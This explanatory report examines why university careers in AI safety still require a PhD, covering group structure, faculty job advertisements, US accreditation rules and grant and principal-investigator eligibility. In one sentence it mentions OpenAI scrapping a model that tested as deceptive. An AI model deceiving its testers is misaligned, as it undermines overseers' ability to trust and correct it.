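# Why Academic Careers in AI Safety Still Require a PhD

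## How a university research group works and where the PhD enters

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. One part of it, alignment, deals with making AI systems pursue the goals people do intend. AI safety researchers work at frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), nonprofits and universities. At universities, they usually work in research groups, each made up of a professor, a few researchers on short contracts and several doctoral students. Grants pay for most of these positions.

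The head of such a group almost always holds a PhD, the highest university research degree, though many of the rules behind this don't mention the degree. Universities generally let only people in certain posts hold grants and supervise doctoral students, and they fill those posts with people who have doctorates.

### What a PhD is

A university awards a PhD (doctor of philosophy, or DPhil at some British universities) to a student who has done original research under supervision, written it up as a thesis (usually called a dissertation in the US) and satisfied examiners. NCSES, the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, counts a degree as a research doctorate only if it requires an original intellectual contribution and does not mainly prepare people to practise a profession. This excludes the physician's MD and the lawyer's JD. American universities awarded 58,131 research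 doctorates in the academic year 2024, and 98.5% of them were PhDs, so in practice a job that requires a research doctorate requires a PhD.

In Britain the doctoral examination has a fairly standard form, which the Quality Assurance Agency for UK Higher Education sets out in its *Characteristics Statement Doctoral Degree* (2020). The candidate submits the thesis and then defends it in an oral examination, the viva. There are usually at least two examiners, at least one of them from outside the university.

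The British national framework of 2014, reproduced in UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires doctoral candidates to create new knowledge good enough to satisfy peer review, extend the forefront of the discipline and merit publication. Individual universities add their own wording. De Montfort University's *Academic standards* also requires the student to have shown an ability "to undertake further research without supervision". This condition is the most relevant to who gets to run a group, since a new professor will have no supervisor. QAA also expects doctoral graduates to be able to manage projects and lead colleagues, but examiners do not fail candidates for poor management and concentrate on the quality and originality of the thesis and how well the candidate defends it.

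How long a PhD takes depends a good deal on the country. The usual British standard is three years. University of Westminster's *What is a PhD* (2024) describes a thesis as something a capable, diligent and properly supervised student can produce in three years of full-time study, and University of Hull's *Standards and criteria for research degrees* give the same figure. Programmes with a substantial taught component often take four years. In continental Europe, the nearest thing to a common norm is the Salzburg Principles, from a 2005 conference on doctoral education, which set three to four years full-time as a rule. EUA-CDE, the European University Association's council for doctoral education, used those principles as the yardstick for its 2025 survey of 217 universities. All of these figures are for how long a doctorate should take, and students may well take longer.

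The American figures, by contrast, measure how long students actually took, and the times are longer. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* covers the 2,595 people who earned computing doctorates in 2024. The median time to graduation was 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from first entering graduate school. The median age at graduation was 30.8. Some of the gap with Europe comes from different starting points. In the European system the doctorate is the third cycle of study, after a bachelor's and a master's degree, whereas American programmes often admit students straight from a bachelor's degree and teach them master's-level courses along the way. The 5.7 years therefore include a master's degree if the student took it at the same university in the same field, or if the doctorate required it.

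A computing PhD is close to necessary for an academic career, but most people who earn one go elsewhere. QAA notes that until the late twentieth century people in Britain took a doctorate primarily to enter the academic profession, and that it remains "an expected qualification for most new entrants to academia". This expectation is a custom, and the QAA document is guidance with no regulatory force. According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, among new computing doctorates who had a definite American job other than a postdoctoral one, the share going into academia fell from 53% in 2004 to 28% in 2024. CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, part of the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American departments, puts the share of new PhDs going to industry at 61.4% in 2025.

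### Who is in a group, and who pays

A professor heads the group and stays while nearly everyone else comes and goes. In the United States, this is usually someone on the tenure track, a sequence of posts leading to permanent employment with strong protection against dismissal. A recruit starts as an assistant professor, and a successful review some years later normally brings tenure and the rank of associate professor. British universities no longer grant tenure in this strict sense, but a lecturer who passes probation has an open-ended contract, which has a similar effect on a research group.

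Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, have finished a PhD and hold a temporary position meant mainly for further research training. Their pay is low compared with what they could earn elsewhere. Among people who finished a computing PhD at an American university in 2024, the median expected salary was $70,000 for those with a postdoc lined up in the United States and $180,000 for those with a job lined up in American industry.

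Doctoral students do much of the day-to-day research. In American computing, they mostly live on the professor's grants. A research assistantship or traineeship was the main source of support for 58% of those who graduated in 2024. In Europe their position varies, and Times Higher Education's *Doctorates more professionalised, candidate status still unclear* (2025) reports that universities there have still not settled whether doctoral candidates are staff, students or both. In both places, someone has to find several years of funding for each doctoral candidate.

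A larger group will also have research scientists, who hold university research posts outside the tenure track. These posts are usually fixed-term and grant-funded. The group may also employ software engineers and administrators.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is an AI safety group with this structure. Its *Our People* page lists ten professors from several universities, among them Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, Bart Selman at Cornell and Michael Wellman at Michigan. Below them are research scientists, a research engineer with more than two decades in the software industry, and seven research fellows, five of whom work under Russell. Some entries are years old (one announces a move to Princeton in July 2018), so the list is a better guide to the Center's structure than to its current size.

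Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center, lists two master's degrees and no doctorate, so a university group can give a senior research title to someone without a PhD. Russell's assistant works inside the Center but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation, so outside bodies can lend a university group staff as well as money.

Two former members of the Center illustrate the usual routes through a group. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, about the median length of an American doctorate, and went on to found FAR AI, a research organisation outside the university. Karthika Mohan arrived with a PhD from UCLA, spent four years as a postdoc under Russell and became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. New university groups come from this second route, which leads from a PhD through a postdoc to a faculty post.

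The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop in June 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists Russell as director of the Center, where Mark Nitzberg is executive director. Russell was still a Berkeley computer science professor in October 2026, when The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* included his comments on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had tested as deceptive. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also names MIT, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon as universities with academic groups working on AI safety.

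### Three permissions

To run a group like this, a person needs a university post, the right to hold grants, and the right to supervise doctoral students. Different people control each of these, but the two rights usually depend on the post.

A department advertises the post, a committee made up mostly of professors picks a candidate, and the university makes the appointment. The PhD matters most directly at this stage. Advertisements word the requirement differently, but 80,000 Hours tells readers thinking of becoming professors that they will "definitely need a PhD".

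Funders seldom pay grants to researchers personally. They pay a host institution, such as a university, which employs the staff. The application also names a principal investigator (PI), who is responsible for the project to both the funder and the university. Because the university must answer for any misspent money, it limits who can be a PI, generally by job title. Professors qualify automatically. Research scientists may qualify at one university and need special approval at another, and postdocs often cannot lead a grant at all. Such a rule can exclude nearly everyone without a PhD even if it doesn't mention the degree.

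When a doctoral student enrols, the university holds one person, the supervisor of record, formally responsible for that student. Other people can help, and in a big group a postdoc may see more of the student than the professor does, but the formal role normally goes to a member of the academic staff. Assistant professors can take on this role and build a group before they have tenure. For example, Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley affiliated with the Center, announced that she would take PhD students in autumn 2025 and asked applicants to mention her name when they applied.

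Suppose an engineer without a doctorate has spent eight years on safety research at a frontier lab and knows a foundation that would give $1 million for a three-year university project on detecting deception in AI models. A university might be happy to hire her as a research scientist. But if research scientists there cannot be PIs, a professor has to put his name on the application and answer to the foundation for the project. Doctoral students who want to work with her also need him or another professor as their supervisor of record. Even if she had the idea, found the donor and directed the work every day, the group would officially be his. If he moved to another university or lost interest, she would need to find another professor willing to take over.

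The engineer was turned down because she wasn't a professor, and she needed a PhD to become one. No one rejected her for lacking the degree itself. Even if a foundation removed every mention of degrees from its own rules, she would be no better off as long as her university accepted only professors as PIs.

The order can vary. Universities can make exceptions for individuals, and some funders award fellowships to a named person before a university provides the post. But someone who relies on an exception has to ask for it, possibly again for each new grant or student, whereas a professor has all three permissions from the first day.

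### Employers outside universities

At a frontier lab or a nonprofit, one organisation hires the researcher, sets the budget and decides who manages whom, and it has no doctoral students of its own to enrol. It can put someone without a PhD in charge of a project if it wants to.

Some of these employers have described what they look for instead of the degree. 80,000 Hours collected several examples, mostly from around 2023. Google DeepMind's safety team said, as a rough test, that a research engineer was probably worth interviewing if they shared the team's interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic was keen to interview any programmer who could add a complicated feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory,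 was open to hiring people with no research background. Fellowships, which pay newcomers to do research under a mentor for a period, can easily do without a degree requirement because they do not make anyone a professor, a PI or a supervisor.

The degree also matters outside universities. The same guide reports that the vast majority of research leads, the people who propose projects and set a team's direction, have a PhD, and that many technical safety jobs require one. But an employer outside academia can decide on its own to waive the requirement for a particular candidate. For the engineer in the example above, her department and her funder would both have to agree, and the university's rules on supervision would have to allow it.

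## Hiring for faculty and research scientist posts

The job advertisement usually determines whether someone without a PhD has any chance of an academic post. Universities list required qualifications separately from preferred ones. A candidate who lacks a preferred qualification can make up for it by being strong elsewhere, but lacking a required one normally ends the application.

The sixteen advertisements come from fourteen universities and institutes in seven countries. Most date from 2025 and 2026, and they cover AI safety, AI more broadly and computer science. They are examples, not a survey, but the pattern is fairly clear. All sixteen ask for a PhD in some form, and only two, both from the same British university, plainly accept experience instead.

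### From the advertisement to tenure

The department first checks each application against the listed requirements. The University of California calls these basic qualifications, and an applicant who lacks one is rejected before anybody compares candidates. For a research post in AI safety and security, UC Berkeley made it a basic qualification to hold a PhD or equivalent international degree at the time of application. Extensive experience in AI safety and in security was only a preferred qualification. The frontier-lab engineer from the earlier example would have that experience but fail the screen for lack of a doctorate, while a new PhD who had never worked on safety would pass.

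Some universities are flexible about when candidates finish the PhD. UC San Diego's 2025 search for an *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)* in AI systems and security accepted a PhD, an equivalent degree or "advancement to candidacy". American doctoral students reach candidacy after passing their qualifying examinations, with mainly the dissertation left to do. UC San Diego used nearly the same wording in a search for professors of AI and public policy. The University of Toronto's advertisement for an *Assistant Professor, Computer Science* allowed candidates to finish by the time of appointment "or shortly thereafter". Departments are flexible for a practical reason, since many good applicants would still have been writing their dissertations when Toronto advertised in October 2025 for jobs starting the following July.

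In *Tenure-track Faculty Positions*, another Canadian advertisement from the same season, Simon Fraser University says that a recruit who is close to finishing a PhD will be hired as an Instructor and promoted to assistant professor once they have the degree. The two pay scales differ by about C$6,000 a year at the bottom and C$35,000 at the top.

None of this helps someone who never began a doctorate. UC San Diego's wording, read literally, might help someone who reached candidacy years ago and went into industry without finishing, though the department may well not have had such people in mind.

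Applicants who pass the screen go to a search committee, which draws up a shortlist based mainly on their research. Toronto looks for publications in top-ranked journals or conferences, and Simon Fraser wants papers at top venues on which the candidate was the main contributor. If the advertisement allowed applicants without a PhD, lacking one weakens an application at this stage but doesn't rule it out. Doctoral students spend years producing the kind of publications committees look for, whereas an engineer at a company may have published as one of twenty authors, or on problems her employer chose, or not at all.

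An engineer applying for these posts would have some things in her favour. Simon Fraser accepts open-source tools that other researchers use, and technology transfer to industry, as evidence of impact. UC San Diego especially encouraged applicants who had built tools. She would find it harder to show teaching experience. The University of Cambridge advertised for an assistant professor at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, with a deadline in February 2026. The post required evidence of excellence in teaching courses, which few engineers can offer. Toronto accepts less formal evidence, such as mentoring students or leading a successful workshop.

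References may hurt her more than teaching does. Toronto asks for three to five letters and wants "strong endorsements by referees of top international stature". Someone with a PhD can normally ask a supervisor who has watched them work for years and whose name other professors recognise. The engineer would need professors who know her through joint papers or projects. A letter from her manager, however glowing, would probably count for less unless the manager was also a well-known researcher, as some at the frontier labs are. UC San Diego collects letters for would-be assistant professors when they apply, so weak letters can keep a junior candidate off the shortlist. For the tenured ranks, it asks only for referees' contact details and doesn't request letters until the finalist stage.

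Shortlisted candidates then visit, give a talk about their research and meet the professors. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, an advertisement for group leaders at a privately endowed German AI institute, gives an example timeline. Applications were due by 15 December 2025. The institute set aside January and February for review, scheduled three days of talks at the end of February and the start of March, and planned to make final decisions in April.

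In American departments, the professors usually vote on the finalists, and a dean and often more senior officials have to approve their recommendation. Someone without a PhD can lose the vote despite meeting every written requirement, because professors are free to prefer a more conventional candidate and seldom have to explain their votes. If she wins, the department may still have to justify an unusual choice to officials who have never met her. At Simon Fraser University in Canada, the board of governors has to approve appointments. British universities more often leave the decision to an interview panel.

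Tenure review comes several years later, commonly in the sixth year in the United States. The department considers the assistant professor's publications, teaching and service to the university, and asks scholars elsewhere to assess her work. The missing degree should matter much less by then, because reviewers can judge her own record directly.

In some countries, new recruits can get a permanent contract sooner. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Assistant Professors in Safe AI*, a Dutch advertisement for founding members of a new centre, offers an 18-month contract that can become permanent after 12 months if the evaluation goes well. The posts still require a PhD, even though Eindhoven plans to judge researchers at the centre mainly on whether they reach its practical targets and "much less on traditional research metrics".

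Hiring a research scientist involves fewer steps. The professor who holds the grant generally chooses the person, perhaps with one or two colleagues, and there is no department-wide vote or tenure review. For its post in AI safety and security, Berkeley asked for a CV, a research statement and contact details for three referees. The written PhD requirement is therefore a larger part of the obstacle than it is for a professorship. If Berkeley had dropped it, a professor who already admired the engineer's work could probably have hired her. If a department had dropped it for a professorship, she would still have had to compete against people who had spent years preparing.

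The requirement also depends on the job title. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* advertisement, for a more junior post, requires only a bachelor's degree. The preferred qualifications are knowledge of some of the literature on AI alignment, an understanding of technical computer science research, some experience of science communication and an interest in historical and policy research.

### What universities accept as equivalent

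Many advertisements follow "PhD" with "or equivalent", which is easy to read too broadly. Berkeley and the Tübingen institute both accept an equivalent international degree, which covers people whose country gives its research doctorate another name, but not people without a doctorate. UC San Diego's "equivalent degree" has much the same effect.

Other universities accept an equivalent to a PhD without saying whether they mean a degree or experience, so an applicant would have to ask. University of Waterloo's *Tenure-track Faculty Positions*, for posts in Canada starting in July 2026, requires a PhD in computer science "or equivalent". University of East Anglia in Britain used almost the same words for a permanent post starting in September 2026, as did Flinders University in Australia for a professor of AI. The distinction might not matter much at East Anglia, which also wanted a strong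 publication record, success in winning grants and experience of supervising PhD students. Few people gain all of these outside a university.

An equivalence clause helps an engineer without a PhD only if it mentions experience. In 2025 the University of York advertised for a *Lecturer in AI Safety* with a "PhD in AI, safety analysis or their combination, or equivalent experience". The post was in a group that works on safety assurance, which means showing with evidence that a complex system is safe enough to use. The group has long-standing links with safety regulators and companies such as Rolls-Royce. Some of the best people in this field have presumably spent their careers in industry, which may be why York accepted experience in place of a PhD.

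York still expected candidates to have publications spanning AI and safety analysis, and research ability that outsiders could verify. Someone whose best work had stayed inside a company would have struggled to meet these requirements, with or without a PhD. But the job suited a newcomer to universities unusually well, because the recruit would spend three years as a research fellow, with teaching optional, before becoming a lecturer in 2028. A gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation supported the fellowship.

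York advertised again in June 2026 for a *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026). It kept the clause about experience but dropped the three years as a research fellow. It also asked for a teaching qualification or a willingness to complete one after starting. Universities rarely let new hires complete a PhD after starting. Simon Fraser's Instructor arrangement comes closest, but it is only for people who have nearly finished.

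York's clause allows the department to appoint someone without a doctorate, but the advertisements don't show whether it has ever done so. A committee can accept equivalent experience in principle and still choose a candidate with a PhD every time because that candidate has more papers and better-known referees.

Several advertisements have no equivalence clause. Cambridge requires a PhD in a relevant field for a post initially funded for three years. The Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* page advertised a one-year post for a senior researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and AI safety, with applications closing in September 2026. Applicants needed a completed PhD in computer science, machine learning or a related subject.

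In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University (2026) asked for a PhD "from a well-recognized university" for posts in responsible AI, so some people with doctorates might not have qualified. National University of Singapore's 2026 advertisement for an *Assistant Professor, Computer Science* included secure and trustworthy AI among its priorities and listed a PhD as the only formal qualification.

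| Employer | Post | Degree wording | Advertised pay | Length of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | Professor, AI systems and security | PhD or equivalent degree, or advancement to candidacy | $146,000–$265,000 a year | Tenured or tenure-track |
| University of York, 2025 | Lecturer in AI safety | PhD or equivalent experience | £45,413–£55,755 a year | Permanent, starting with three years as a research fellow |
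| University of York, 2026 | Lecturer in AI safety | PhD or equivalent experience | £46,049–£56,535 a year | Permanent |
| Oxford Martin School | Senior researcher, interpretability and AI safety | Completed PhD | £49,119–£58,265 a year | One year, with a possible second |
| Eindhoven University of Technology | Assistant professor, safe AI | PhD | €4,537–€6,209 a month | 18 months, then possibly permanent |
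| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Principal investigator, AI and machine learning | PhD or equivalent international degree | No figure | Six years initially |
| Simon Fraser University | Assistant professor, computing science | PhD by the start date, or Instructor rank until completion | C$104,700–C$163,322 a year | Tenure-track |
| University of Waterloo | Professor, computer science | PhD or equivalent | C$160,000–C$210,000 a year | Tenure-track or tenured |
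| National University of Singapore | Assistant professor, computer science | PhD | No figure | Tenure-track |

Pay varies a lot between countries. Eindhoven's monthly salaries come to roughly €63,000 to €87,000 a year with holiday pay and the year-end bonus. UC San Diego's range covers every rank from assistant to full professor, so a new recruit can expect a salary nearer the bottom. York's lecturers earn far less than either, and Oxford's senior researcher earns only slightly more than a York lecturer, on a contract that may end after a year. Frontier labs pay much more than any of these universities, so an experienced engineer would usually take a pay cut even if she got the job.

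### What American accreditors require

A department that wanted to hire the engineer might worry about its accreditor. American accreditors are private bodies that inspect colleges and universities. Universities take their rules seriously because students can use federal financial aid only at accredited schools. The rules on faculty qualifications are looser than one might expect, and some have become looser recently.

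NECHE's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026) apply to members of the New England Commission of Higher Education, including MIT. The version in force since July 2026 names no degree that faculty must hold and requires only that their preparation and qualifications be "appropriate to the nature of their assignments". A newer accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, has proposed a similarly open requirement for faculty of "appropriate number and qualifications", according to AAUP's *CPHE standards side by side* (2026), a comparison of the proposed wordings by the American Association of University Professors.

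The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), another large accreditor, has a more detailed rule but also leaves the decision to the university. According to HLC's *Adopted Policy Changes*, its board revised the rule in November 2023 to stress that each institution is responsible for deciding how to establish that its instructors are qualified. The institution can consider degrees, progress towards a degree, equivalent experience or a mixture.

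HLC's *Institutional Policies and Procedures for Determining Faculty Qualifications* (2025) allows universities to judge instructors' qualifications by degrees or by experience. If a university relies on degrees, an instructor should normally hold one at least a level above the course they teach, though a degree at the same level is enough in a doctoral programme. If it relies on experience, it could set a minimum amount or count research and recognised achievement, but years of classroom teaching are not enough on their own. An engineer with a strong research record could therefore qualify to teach doctoral students if her university had a written policy allowing it and applied it consistently. HLC's reviewers look at the policy and are not expected to assess individual instructors.

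The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC) has traditionally come closest to asking for a doctorate. SACSCOC's *Faculty Credentials* (2018) gives guidelines that define qualifications by degree. Undergraduate teachers need at least a master's degree in most cases, and graduate teachers need a doctorate or other terminal degree (the highest degree usual in the field), which in computer science is the PhD. The standard behind these guidelines only requires a university to justify and document its faculty's qualifications. SACSCOC's *Resource Manual for The Principles of Accreditation* calls for professional judgement when someone qualifies on other grounds, and it treats such qualifications as especially important in technical fields.

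A PhD reduces paperwork. Wake Forest University's *SACSCOC and faculty rosters* describes how the university prepared for its 2026 review, in which it had to show that qualified people had taught every course in two terms. For many instructors, confirming a terminal degree in the right field was enough. Others might have to supply more, such as a list of relevant publications or an account of their professional experience. The extra work for the department is small compared with a search that lasts half a year.

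SACSCOC has been moving in the same direction as the other accreditors. The June 2026 draft standards in its *Principles Review* (2026) set no number of graduate credit hours for faculty. Each university would write its own policy. At a routine review, it would list only its exceptions to that policy, instead of accounting for all its faculty as before. For each exception, it would record the person's highest degree, the courses they teach, the experience it accepted in place of the usual credential, and why teaching quality would not suffer.

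One of the draft's examples of people who might qualify through experience is close to the engineer's case. It describes a cybersecurity professional who has spent a career breaking into company systems and now teaches ethical hacking. SACSCOC would still typically expect a terminal degree for graduate teaching. The draft also names AI as an emerging field where universities may need to explain more fully how a teacher's experience and training fit the course. The committee warned that the draft would change.

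Berkeley and San Diego have a different accreditor, so the rules above don't explain the wording of their advertisements. But NECHE, HLC and SACSCOC cover a large part of American higher education, and all three allow universities to hire a professor without a doctorate. They also give existing professors much of the say. NECHE expects faculty to have a "substantive voice" in matters of faculty qualifications, and HLC expects them to play a substantial part in setting the policy. A department that insists on the PhD is therefore mostly following its own preference or its university's.

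HLC's faculty requirements cover only people who teach, and universities set their own qualifications for other staff. A university accredited by HLC therefore can't cite those requirements as its reason for demanding a PhD from a research scientist with no teaching duties.

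## Who may apply for and hold research grants

The funder decides who may apply for a research grant, the host institution decides which of its staff may be principal investigators, and reviewers judge whether the applicant can do the work. A PhD can matter to all three. Few funders require one, though, and an applicant without a PhD may well have more trouble with her own university than with the funder.

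### Grants that require a doctorate

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) regards its CAREER awards as its most prestigious for early-career faculty. For the 2026 competition, NSF (2026) required applicants to hold a doctorate by the July deadline. They also had to be untenured assistant professors, or the equivalent, in at least half-time tenure-track posts that included both research and teaching.

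NSF is strict about the degree. According to NSF's *FAQ* (2022), a candidate who has defended a thesis but doesn't have the official, dated diploma by the deadline can't apply that year. NSF is more flexible about the position, and someone off the tenure track may qualify if the job includes substantial research and teaching and the department expects it to last for the five years of the award. The head of department certifies this in a letter.

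These rules give an American department a reason to hesitate before hiring an assistant professor without a PhD, even though its accreditor would probably allow it. The new hire couldn't compete for a CAREER award, which is worth at least $400,000 in computing, while colleagues with PhDs who were hired the same year could apply up to three times.

The European Research Council funds research in any field at institutions in the EU and associated countries. It requires a doctorate for two of its five main grants.

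| ERC grant | Doctorate required? | Maximum basic grant | 2027 budget | Expected number of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Yes, defended in the 10 years before 2027 | €1.5 million | €594 million | 373 |
| Consolidator | Yes, defended 5 to 15 years before 2027 | €2 million | €618 million | 296 |
| Advanced | No | €2.5 million | €798 million | 311 |
| Synergy | No | €10 million, shared by two to four PIs | €500 million | 48 |
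| Plus | No | €7 million | €210 million | 30 |

The three grants without a degree requirement account for about 55% of the money but only 37% of the awards, and they are mostly unsuitable for somebody starting out. The Starting Grant is for researchers setting up their first team. Applicants should have shown some independence, for instance by publishing an important paper without their PhD supervisor. An engineer without a PhD can't apply, even if she has published important papers independently.

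The ERC describes the Advanced Grant as open to all researchers but intends it for established research leaders with significant achievements. Most people reach that position by running a group for years, which usually requires a professorship. The Plus and Synergy grants are a little more promising for a younger applicant, because the ERC compares each person with others at the same career stage, but it expects to make only 78 of these awards across all fields.

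A private institute or even a company can host an ERC grant if it signs a binding letter of support, and the ERC can accommodate a self-employed principal investigator where there is a good reason. A mid-career researcher without a PhD could therefore apply for an Advanced Grant without ever having worked at a university, but she would have to persuade a panel that her record compares with that of senior professors.

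### Grants that require a particular job or contract

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. This large funding round was only for alignment, and applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, or more in exceptional cases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant period, but set no conditions about degrees. The Institute noted that universities don't typically employ their PhD students, so most students could join a project but not lead it. If a student led a shortlisted application, the Institute would ask the team to name an employee as lead instead.

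As a result, an engineer with no doctorate and a two-year contract could lead a project, while a doctoral student a few months from finishing could not. Doctoral students were eligible if their university employed them, as some universities in Europe do.

The Institute also welcomed independent researchers, including people who wanted to leave company jobs to work on alignment. It said it would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the grant, but elsewhere in the same document it promised only to consider this case by case. They needed a host because the funders signed the agreement with the host, made it responsible for any outside collaborators and normally paid monthly in arrears. A lone researcher would have had to cover project costs until the money arrived.

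The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than 8% of applications succeeded, but well over half of those shortlisted did. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million as more governments, philanthropies and companies, including some frontier labs, joined the coalition behind it. The larger fund averages roughly £450,000 per project.

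Researchers who missed this round may have to wait. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners, it promised to open another round in the summer. It has since said on the *Alignment Project* website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Its smaller Challenge Fund offered researchers at eligible universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*).

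The main British public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has an unusually open general policy. UKRI's *Individual eligibility* names people without a PhD and people outside academia among those who may lead projects, provided they demonstrate the capability the project needs. However, some individual calls have narrower rules.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that covers computing, offers its *New Investigator Award* only to academic employees at the level of "lecturer or equivalent". Under older conditions for EPSRC grants, UKRI also accepted people on fixed-term contracts that would outlast the project, if the university promised them the support it would give a permanent employee. Those conditions excluded holders of postdoctoral fellowships.

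EPSRC's rule about lecturers excludes most people without a PhD, because British universities normally expect lecturers to have one. But NSF's CAREER rules are stricter. If York used its equivalence clause to appoint a lecturer in AI safety without a doctorate, that lecturer would meet EPSRC's condition about the post, while an American assistant professor without a doctorate would still be ineligible for a CAREER award.

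EDI Hub+, a British body that works on equality, diversity and inclusion in research, widened EPSRC's standard eligibility rules for its own 2026 grants. Its *Flexible Fund Round 2 (2026) Full Call Guidance* does not require a project lead to have an academic post or a PhD, and technicians and grant managers are welcome to apply.

### Grants open to anyone at an eligible institution

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals for research on trustworthy AI. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* requires the organisation that receives the money to be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, or the equivalent elsewhere, which covers universities and nonprofit research organisations. Companies can take part as partners but can't lead.

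Schmidt Sciences doesn't ask for a degree or a rank. It expects the team to have the capacity and expertise to finish the project, and it tells junior faculty that they can apply if they can show they would succeed. A new nonprofit can apply before it has charitable status, as long as it obtains that status by the final stage of selection.

NSF's *Chapter I*, part of the guide that governs most of its grants, has the employer submit the proposal and doesn't require the principal investigator to have a doctorate. NSF won't fund unaffiliated individuals directly, because recipients of federal money must show they can follow detailed rules on costs and audits. It also discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals and suggests they work as research assistants to faculty members instead.

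NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), the NSF call that matters most to a computing researcher, sets "no restrictions or limits" on who may serve as PI. The programme has up to $280 million a year for as many as 600 awards, each worth up to $1 million over a maximum of four years. An earlier NSF computing call required each PI to hold a tenured or tenure-track position or a full-time paid job in research or teaching. A full-time research scientist would have met that condition, so even then NSF's own rules were not much of an obstacle to her.

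*Request for Proposals* (2025), from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, invited applications for technical AI safety research from experts and from people who had barely thought about the topics. Graduate students could apply, and applicants began with a 300-word summary. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million, in grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, stated in a separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance that "Anyone is eligible to apply", including people working independently. The deadline listed for that call was 25 January 2026.

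One kind of grant in Open Philanthropy's technical call closely followed the academic career path. It offered start-up money for new university labs, but only to new faculty members and people already looking for a faculty job. An engineer without a PhD could ask this funder for money to run a project or start a nonprofit far more easily than for money to start a university lab.

### Stanford's rule on who may be a PI

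A university can restrict who may be a PI much more than the funder does. Stanford University's strict policy, *Principal Investigator Eligibility and Criteria for Exceptions*, limits the role on externally funded projects to members of the Academic Council (essentially Stanford's professors) and certain medical faculty. The same limit applies to co-PIs, whom Stanford treats as equivalent to PIs.

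Stanford limits who can be a principal investigator (PI) because PIs set the intellectual direction of research and are responsible for training graduate students. The policy doesn't list a PhD as a general requirement for PIs, and it mentions degrees only in exceptions for particular groups. One exception, a pilot scheme due to end in April 2026, let staff of shared research facilities lead certain projects only if they had an MD or were at PhD level.

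Even for an open call such as Schmidt Sciences' or NSF's, a Stanford research scientist therefore needs a waiver. Stanford offers several kinds.

Permission to lead a grant is easiest to get for work that doesn't involve building a group, such as a conference or workshop. A researcher can also lead a career development award, a grant meant to advance her own career, if an established professor agrees to mentor her and has lab space for her. Such an award can never support a graduate student. If it pays for a postdoc, she can supervise the day-to-day research, while a faculty member is responsible for the postdoc's overall career mentoring.

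A more useful waiver covers projects within a large interdisciplinary programme. The programme must have a professor as its director and involve several faculty members and more than one discipline, and Stanford must expect it to outlast any one faculty member. The researcher's project must be an important part of the programme and need no extra space. The waiver applies only if no professor in the programme is qualified to take responsibility for the project's scientific direction.

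For anything else, she needs what Stanford calls a rare exception. The policy lists six conditions:

- The project meets a need of Stanford's, in an area that nobody there currently covers but that a sponsoring professor considers directly relevant to the faculty's research or teaching.
- Stanford can't get the project funded or carry it out effectively unless this person is the PI, which generally means that no professor is available to direct it.
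- Her qualifications give assurance that the work will meet Stanford's standards.
- The project needs no additional space.
- A qualified faculty member looks after the education of each graduate student involved.
- Stanford can stop the work when the need for it ends or the sponsoring professor is no longer available.

### Applying for a waiver

Suppose Stanford has hired the frontier-lab engineer from the earlier example as a research scientist, and the foundation is still willing to pay $1 million for her project. A professor has to request the waiver for her, and the head of department, the dean of the school and the university's Dean of Research all have to approve it. The signed approvals go with her proposal to the office that handles outside funding, so she needs all of them before she can submit it.

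The foundation's $1 million wouldn't be enough, because Stanford states that research can be important and have outside funding available but still not meet a need of the university. She would have to find a professor who thinks the project is highly relevant to the faculty's work, and then argue that no professor is available to direct it. That argument would be hard to make at a university with many AI researchers. Two Stanford scientists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, won one of the Alignment Project's grants for work on making AI training more predictable.

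Even if she got the waiver, it would cover only this project for a fixed period, and she would need another for her next grant. It would also be a poor basis for a permanent group, because Stanford must be able to stop the work if her sponsor leaves. Stanford's examples of past exceptions include visiting faculty, newly chosen professors awaiting final approval, and staff winding down a project after its PI had become unavailable. None of them is much like a research scientist starting a new line of work.

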